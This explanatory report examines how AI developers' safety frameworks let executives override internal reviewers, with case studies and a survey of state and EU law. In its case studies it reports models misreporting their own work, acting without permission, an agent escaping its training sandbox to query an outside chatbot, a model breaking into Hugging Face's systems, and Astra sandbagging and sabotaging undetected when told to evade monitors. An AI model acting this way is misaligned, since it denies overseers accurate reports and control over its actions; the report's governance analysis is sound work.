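At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a new model, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic needs its board's approval in at least one special case. Leaders at both companies can study the evidence behind a warning before deciding whether to accept it, which a trial sponsor normally can't do.

These arrangements come from the companies' own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the usual contents of such frameworks but adds that each one is unique. OpenAI's rules are therefore a poor guide to how Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI would handle the same disagreement.

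### How a recommendation moves through OpenAI

The latest published version of OpenAI's rules appears to be its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

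The framework sets two thresholds for each ability. A model with "High" capability would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. Staff first run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's members as safety leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts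 to misuse the model.

If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report covers the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release or ask for more evidence about the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

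OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible if two safeguards would work equally well but one would delay the launch by six months. But the instruction might encourage the group to ask for less than it wants, as a monitoring committee might if it expected the sponsor to resist.

The group sends its recommendation and reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", so reviewers who are unhappy with a model can't block it by refusing to finish their review.

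The group does make a few decisions. When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the group makes "the final determination", so an executive can't avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. It is less clear what would happen if leadership disagreed with one of these rulings, since leadership makes all the final decisions under the same framework.

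Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, who has the last word when the group can't agree. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. Trial sponsors generally choose their monitoring committees too, but a cardiologist who loses a committee seat still has a hospital job, while an advisory group member who annoys the chief executive could lose both the seat and the job. OpenAI lets any employee report suspected violations of the framework and promises to investigate, but overruling the advisory group isn't a violation.

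### Putting a refusal in writing

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, as well as the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. If the chief executive rejected the group's advice, there would therefore be a record of that advice, and many employees could learn what the group had recommended.

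The framework doesn't specifically require leadership to explain to the group why it rejected their advice, so it is weaker in this respect than the Dutch rule on rejected advice in clinical trials. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's promise to publish information about major releases, including the test results and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". An honest account would probably include the objections of the company's own reviewers. But OpenAI can redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property, and it hasn't promised to disclose disagreements.

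In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new one applies to smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

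It also requires more explanation. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it must document why, taking account of the advisory group's recommendations, and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. This would be awkward for a chief executive who wanted to release a model against the group's advice, because somebody would have to explain why the risk was acceptable when the reviewers thought it wasn't. Still, the document could give reasons for going ahead without answering each of the reviewers' objections.

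### What OpenAI's board hears

The first version of OpenAI's framework, adopted on 18 December 2023, allowed the board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" (OpenAI, 2023). The 2025 version keeps this wording. The larger change is in how the board would learn of decisions it might want to reverse.

Under the 2023 version, the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, sent a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. When the group's chair sent a case to leadership, the chair also shared it with the board, including a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them. OpenAI promised that the board would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask". The board could request outside audits of the test results, and leadership was to consult the board when appointing the advisory group. Leadership could change how often the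 monthly reports came, but directors would normally have seen the group's advice at the same time as the chief executive did.

The 2025 version does not require any of these automatic reports. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand any information it needs. These powers are broad, but they mainly help a director who already suspects a problem.

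| Question | December 2023 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who appoints the advisers? | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Must OpenAI record the advice? | Yes | Yes |
| Must leadership explain a refusal to the group? | Unsaid | Unsaid |
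| Does the board automatically receive the advice? | Yes | Unsaid, but its committee can demand reports |
| Can the board reverse the decision? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a release need the board's approval? | No | No |

Between the two versions, OpenAI partly filled this gap. It had set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and in September it announced that this would become an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee had four members and did not include OpenAI's chief executive. The chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

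According to that announcement, company leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee would continue to get regular reports on current and future models. Along with the full board, it would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The wording does not make clear whether the committee could delay a release by itself or would need the other directors to agree. OpenAI (2025) restated the power to delay in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris.

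In 2023 the board was to receive reports from the people who ran the tests and from the chair of the advisory group. In the 2024 briefings it hears mainly from company leadership, whose decisions it is supposed to check. The committee was also to have "regular engagement" with safety and security staff, who could tell it about a dispute. But OpenAI didn't promise that anyone would inform the committee whenever leadership rejected the group's advice, and an executive could accurately brief it on a model's test results without mentioning the rejection.

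The 2025 framework mentions reversing decisions but not delaying releases. This probably makes little difference before a launch, because a board that reverses a decision to release a model has delayed it. After a launch, the board may act too late. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo harm the model has already done. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back.

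The 2026 governance framework largely keeps this arrangement and refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. It describes the committee as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes, but does not specify whether that board could stop a release. OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general also cover the committee.

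### Reversing a decision and approving one

A board that can reverse a decision and a board that must approve it could both stop a dangerous release. But if the board does nothing, the release can go ahead only if the board's approval is not required.

Suppose the advisory group recommends that OpenAI hold back a model, and the chief executive rejects the advice two days before the launch. A board that can only reverse decisions has those two days to hear about the disagreement, understand a technical argument, meet and find a majority against the chief executive. If nobody tells the directors, or if they split evenly, the model is released. Requiring the board's approval for the release would prevent it in both cases.

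Requiring board approval also changes who has to make an effort. A chief executive who needs the directors' votes must present the case to them and answer their questions. If no vote is required, a worried director has to ask for documents, persuade colleagues and openly oppose the chief executive. Many directors would presumably need to be very worried to do this, particularly if the chief executive had a plausible argument and competitors were about to launch similar models.

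An ethics board must approve a clinical trial before it starts, and FDA can stop it later. OpenAI's board, like FDA, has to learn about a danger before it can act, but the board can question the company's staff at any time.

Requiring directors to approve releases also has weaknesses. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever, and directors who had to approve every one might soon stop reading the reports carefully. They would hear about each launch beforehand but not necessarily hear both sides, so they could approve a bad decision because the chief executive's summary left out the reviewers' strongest objection.

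OpenAI has adopted a rule that makes pausing research the default after a serious security alert. In August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a new way of monitoring models during training and testing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

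Under that rule, staff don't have to convince the chief executive that something is wrong, because their uncertainty is itself a reason to stop. The advisory group has no comparable power over releases, though pausing a test for an afternoon costs far less than postponing a product. OpenAI doesn't say whether an executive could order the teams to carry on.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires approval in a situation where a company might be especially tempted to ignore its reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

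The policy requires Anthropic to produce Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the reports assess overall and marginal risk and give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A model that could help terrorists might have a high overall risk but a low marginal risk if they could easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic can therefore use a report to warn that the whole industry is taking unacceptable risks, while still deciding to go ahead itself.

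GovAI reports that if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the company needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. It makes sense to require a second opinion here because executives at any company can tell themselves that stopping would achieve nothing when their competitors would continue, and this argument becomes more tempting as the competition gets closer.

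But the requirement depends on how the company justifies its decision. If executives conclude that a model's overall risk is low, they don't need to rely on marginal risk, so this requirement presumably doesn't apply. A reviewer who thought the overall risk was high would then be disputing the judgement that had made approval unnecessary.

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The board doesn't have to approve the change, but it could reverse the decision afterwards.

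OpenAI has committed to telling the public when it lowers its safeguards because of a competitor, but not when it rejects its own reviewers' advice. This is odd, because rejecting that advice could be at least as dangerous. Public acknowledgement also brings less scrutiny than Anthropic's approval process, since outsiders can't examine the confidential evidence. But some directors may be indebted to the chief executive in a way that outsiders aren't.

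Since version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them, so the company can't hire a friendly reviewer over the Trust's objections. OpenAI's advisory group and most monitoring committees lack this protection, because OpenAI's leadership or the trial sponsor picks the members.

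Some people at Anthropic are also responsible for making sure the company follows its policy. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer for this purpose, and the company has a separate policy on reporting violations and protecting the staff who report them. Executives can also be more cautious than their rules require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

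### Changing the rules

Whoever makes the final decision also has some power to change who makes it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the usual process. The chief executive can therefore reject the group's advice about its own powers. The board could reverse a change to the framework, but the framework doesn't require the board's approval.

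In September 2024, OpenAI promised that the board's committee would approve an "integrated safety and security framework" for releases. It isn't clear how this relates to the framework OpenAI published seven months later, which doesn't mention the committee's approval. Under the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI must show the committee any material changes to the 2025 framework and publish them with a justification within 30 days, which would at least make it hard to weaken those rules quietly.

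OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, apparently before finishing the rewrite, it announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it left the final decision about whether they were adequate to OpenAI's leadership.

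A company can also weaken its reviewers without changing the rules, by reorganising the staff who supply their evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have needed the team to write its monthly reports to the board. The 2025 version requires reports on capabilities and safeguards but doesn't specify which team writes them, so OpenAI could break up the team and still comply.

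### Leaders who can read the results

Blinding makes it hard for a trial sponsor to argue with its monitoring committee. The chief executive of an AI company can read the same reports as the company's internal reviewers, ask staff to repeat a test, or consult another expert, and none of this makes the test results less reliable or the model harder to sell. The reviewers therefore lack one of the main sources of a monitoring committee's influence.

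They also have to defend judgements that are harder to reduce to numbers. The MOXCON board could point to a death count that had crossed a preset boundary. OpenAI also sets thresholds in advance for its automated tests, but treats them only as indications. Its finding about whether a model has reached High capability also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The advisory group must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

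Suppose outside testers get past a model's safeguards after 40 hours of trying. The reviewers might oppose release because they think this is too easy, while the chief executive might support it because he thinks few terrorists would keep trying that long. OpenAI's rule against releasing a High-capability model without adequate safeguards doesn't settle this disagreement, because leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate. Similarly, a US drug sponsor must stop a trial if the risk is unreasonable, but the sponsor determines whether it is.

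A chief executive's access to the results can also help the reviewers. An executive who can examine the evidence doesn't have to take an unwelcome warning on trust, and may find the evidence convincing. The reviewers have also usually spent longer on the details, so an executive who wants to overrule them has to study those details or rely on someone else who has.

More people can also object at OpenAI than in a blinded trial. In a trial, only the committee and a few statisticians know how bad the figures are, and confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from speaking out. Any OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations. An executive who released a model against that advice would have read the same warning as the reviewers, and would work with people who knew about it.

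## What has happened when AI safety reviewers advised caution?

AI developers have held back or changed several models after their own researchers or outside testers raised concerns, and have released others despite similar concerns. Few of these cases involved a formal recommendation. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advising against a release, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's leaders would follow such advice. The known case closest to an override happened at Google in 2023, and the people involved disagree about whether the reviewers were supposed to make a recommendation.

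As in clinical trials, a company can override its reviewers only after they have made a recommendation. If it makes a product available to the public before they have seen it, it has skipped the review. If a tester tells a manager that a model seems odd, that is an informal warning, which nobody has to record or answer. Press reports tend to describe any of these three as a company ignoring its safety staff, but requiring reviews to come first would prevent only skipped reviews.

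### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns about the model during internal testing, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

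The public accounts of the decision don't seem to mention the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI described its general procedure seven weeks later in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The advisory group "may" check the decision at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. So the group doesn't necessarily review every decision. GPT-6.1 also failed tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions, which are not among the three dangerous abilities the Preparedness Framework covers.

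It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI acted on its researchers' findings, but not that it followed a formal recommendation. Jain publicly explained the decision, but it isn't clear who made it.

Several circumstances made it easier to hold the model back. OpenAI already had a new flagship model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than four weeks earlier. A launch would also have looked reckless at the time. In June the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over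 security concerns*).

Still, OpenAI gave up a valuable model. GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and the company dropped it on the eve of its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

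The week before, OpenAI had also suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The suspension followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the work only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm, though it isn't clear that the rule already applied to this work.

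### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

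OpenAI seems to have held back a model that was clearly worse than its predecessor and released one that was about as good. That is a reasonable standard if the tests are reliable. Mowshowitz doubts that they are, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a new model could match the old one's score and still be less safe in ordinary use. OpenAI also rejected GPT-6.1 partly for misreporting its own work and then released a successor with a milder form of a similar fault, which is a little uncomfortable.

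### The warnings about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused part of its latest model's training for two weeks. Anthropic, by contrast, said its own most capable models did not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

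OpenAI's own rules for Critical models were part of the reason for this delay, but no such rule backed a separate worry about monitoring Astra. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra revealed far less of its reasoning than other leading models. AInauten's *Researchers fear safety disaster ahead of OpenAI's Astra release*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says that researchers feared this would make Astra dangerously hard to monitor, and that some called it one of the worst developments for AI safety so far. The summary doesn't name the researchers or mention a formal recommendation.

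OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, conceded much of the researchers' point. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

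OpenAI argued that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This evidence is relevant, but it is less convincing because Astra had also become better at avoiding detection. OpenAI says Astra evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to. The researchers' warning was public before the launch and OpenAI replied to its substance, which is more than many informal warnings achieve, but OpenAI still released the model.

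### Outside testers

Developers also ask outside organisations to test models before release. These testers can't block a launch, but they can sometimes publish what they found.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that OpenAI fixed quickly. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, received access to the model on 26 October. It tested an early version without one layer of protection, the classifiers that look for dangerous biological requests. This version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and a week later received updated versions, one of which refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of protections had refused throughout, so the flaw might never have reached the public. The fix also took little effort, and OpenAI launched the model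 11 days after supplying the updates.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because of how often Apollo found it scheming and deceiving. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model that May. Anthropic said later training had largely fixed the problem, and released the finished model. This didn't override Apollo's published advice, which covered only the early version, but it was Anthropic, rather than Apollo, that judged the later version good enough.

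Testers may also run out of time or access before they can reach a conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testers could not verify that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, which left the public relying on OpenAI's word. OpenAI didn't have to reject a recommendation to proceed, because it didn't need the testers' approval.

### Google's Bard

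In March 2023, Google released Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month that two of the company's reviewers had written a risk assessment recommending that Google block the release, because they thought the chatbot wasn't ready. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the head of the reviewers' group removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

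The head of the group disputed this. She said that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the debates over its safety. Bloomberg reported that senior leaders had made the decision after receiving the edited assessment.

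If the sources are right, the reviewers gave formal advice and Google acted against it. But the leaders who approved the launch may not have known that the reviewers wanted to stop it. Clinical trials have better safeguards against decision-makers not learning what a monitoring committee advised. At Novo Nordisk, for instance, the committee's chair signs the recommendation, and no manager edits it before it reaches the people who decide.

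Google had been more cautious when it had less competition. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had refused to release an earlier Google chatbot, and had told its developers at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. This was before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers may have believed that Bard was safer than the earlier chatbot, but the company also had much more to lose by waiting.

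### Skipped and hurried reviews

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

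Microsoft skipped the board's review, so it had no advice to reject. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Microsoft said reviewers had approved the wider release in early 2023. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

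The Wall Street Journal later reported that the safety staff had nine days, and that further analysis after the launch found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. According to OpenAI's milder published report on the model, the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating it borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for everything else. The rules at the time allowed the release of models rated medium, so this recommendation, one of the few from the group to be published, didn't block the launch. The staff complained that they had too little time to check their work, which even perfect compliance with the group's advice would not have fixed.

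### Advice that is hard to measure

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published that May, it said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI decided to launch it, and later called this the wrong decision.

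The testers had given an informal warning rather than a recommendation to stop. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could back up their impression, so it would have been hard to turn the warning into a formal recommendation. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement. Testers can now cite that promise, but a manager must still decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

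Advisers seem to have had more success against a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had scheduled the feature for December 2025, but delayed it several times and shelved it in early 2026. Circlo, a website that summarised the dispute, reports that an advisory board strongly objected because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children might see harmful material. OpenAI also had unresolved technical problems, so it isn't clear how much the objections mattered. The delays suggest that the company did not immediately accept the advice.

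### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

| Case | Who urged caution | What form it took | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Nobody beforehand | Skipped review | Ran the test |
| Bard, 2023 | Two Google reviewers | Written advice to block, reportedly removed by a manager | Released it |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI safety staff | Complaints about hurried tests | Released it |
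| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | Informal unease | Released it, then withdrew it |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Written advice against deployment | Released a later version |
| ChatGPT erotica, 2025–26 | An advisory board | Strong objections | Delayed it, then shelved it |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unnamed researchers | Informal warnings about monitoring | Released it and disclosed the problem |
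| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI researchers | Poor test results | Dropped it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | Written findings about one safeguard | Fixed it, then released it |

Only the Bard and Claude Opus 4 cases clearly involve written advice not to go ahead. Google released Bard, and Anthropic didn't release the version Apollo had warned about. Two cases are too few to calculate a meaningful compliance rate.

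The cases are also a skewed sample. Unhappy employees told journalists about some, and companies announced others that made them look careful. If reviewers asked for two more weeks of testing and got one, neither side would have much reason to talk about it.

Concerns that a developer resolves early are even harder to count. SecureBio's discovery is public because SecureBio wrote about it. If an OpenAI employee had found the same flaw, a colleague might have fixed it before the model reached the advisory group. A company might therefore never produce a formal recommendation against release, either because its staff act on every warning or because its reviewers have given up objecting.

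OpenAI has begun to publish more about its failures. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to 日本時事新聞. This lets the group make a decision instead of only giving advice. But the policy covers safeguard failures, so it probably wouldn't require OpenAI to disclose that its chief executive had rejected the group's advice.

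## Which outside powers already stand behind AI safety reviewers?

Several outside bodies could act against an AI developer that released a model against its own reviewers' advice, but most of them would probably never learn of the disagreement. US states can fine a company for breaking its published safety rules, and the European Commission can press a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. None of the state laws gives an official a power like FDA's to put a drug trial on hold.

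Suppose a large Californian developer finishes a model in March 2027. Testers can get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, so the internal review body advises leadership in writing not to release it. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and releases the model anyway. The company's safety framework gives the chief executive the final decision, and the model hasn't hurt anybody so far.

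| Power | Would it learn of the override? | Could it demand reasons? | Could it punish the company? | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if someone reports it | Not specifically | Only for breaking its framework or another duty | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if someone reports it | Perhaps, under future rules | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Perhaps through an auditor, from 2028 | Not specifically | Much as in California | No |
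| EU AI Act | Probably, if the company describes its decision honestly | Yes | Yes, with large fines | Yes, in the EU |
| OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general | Its safety committee might; the attorneys general might not | The committee could | Unclear | The committee could |
| White House Accord | The board might; the government might not | No | No | No |

### California and a company's own rules

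California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. Such risks include an incident that could kill more than 50 people.

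California's SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a developer's own framework legally binding. If the developer breaks them, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which the law firm Steptoe puts at up to $1 million per violation.

But the framework in the example let the chief executive decide, so the release broke no promise. If the company had promised never to release a model without its reviewers' approval, the same release would have been illegal. SB 53 therefore protects reviewers only as far as their employer has chosen to protect them, and it might discourage companies from promising reviewers a veto. A company that regrets such a promise can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

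The company doesn't have to tell the state that its reviewers objected, either. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about compliance with the framework. It would be false for the company to write that its reviewers had found the safeguards adequate, but if it wrote only that "we" had found them adequate, it could argue that this was true because the chief executive speaks for the company. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

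The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Being the first AI company that California had punished for ignoring the company's own safety rules would probably hurt more. Under the amendments, public reports also no longer include risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Developers instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

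### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

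The group, the Midas Project, argued that this classification triggered further duties. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

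OpenAI said it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that second ability. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone with the power to fine OpenAI was looking into it.

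OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but it is uncomfortable for a company to write a rule, find it ambiguous and then settle the ambiguity in its own favour in the document that accompanies the release. If the attorney general routinely accepted this, companies could avoid penalties by drafting loosely. A severe penalty for an honest mistake might also encourage loose drafting, since lawyers would then advise companies to promise as little as possible.

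A similar argument arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project agreed with him. Neither could make OpenAI answer. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can bring a case for violating a framework, and nothing obliges the attorney general to explain a decision not to bring one.

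OpenAI's own reviewers are not known to have objected in either dispute. If the Safety Advisory Group had advised in writing that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards, OpenAI would have found it much harder to present its reading as the natural one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard resembles the test FDA applies before it puts a trial on hold, and a review body's written objection would have been strong evidence that a risk was unreasonable. The governor and legislature later agreed on a version that dropped the ban and is much closer to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according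 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

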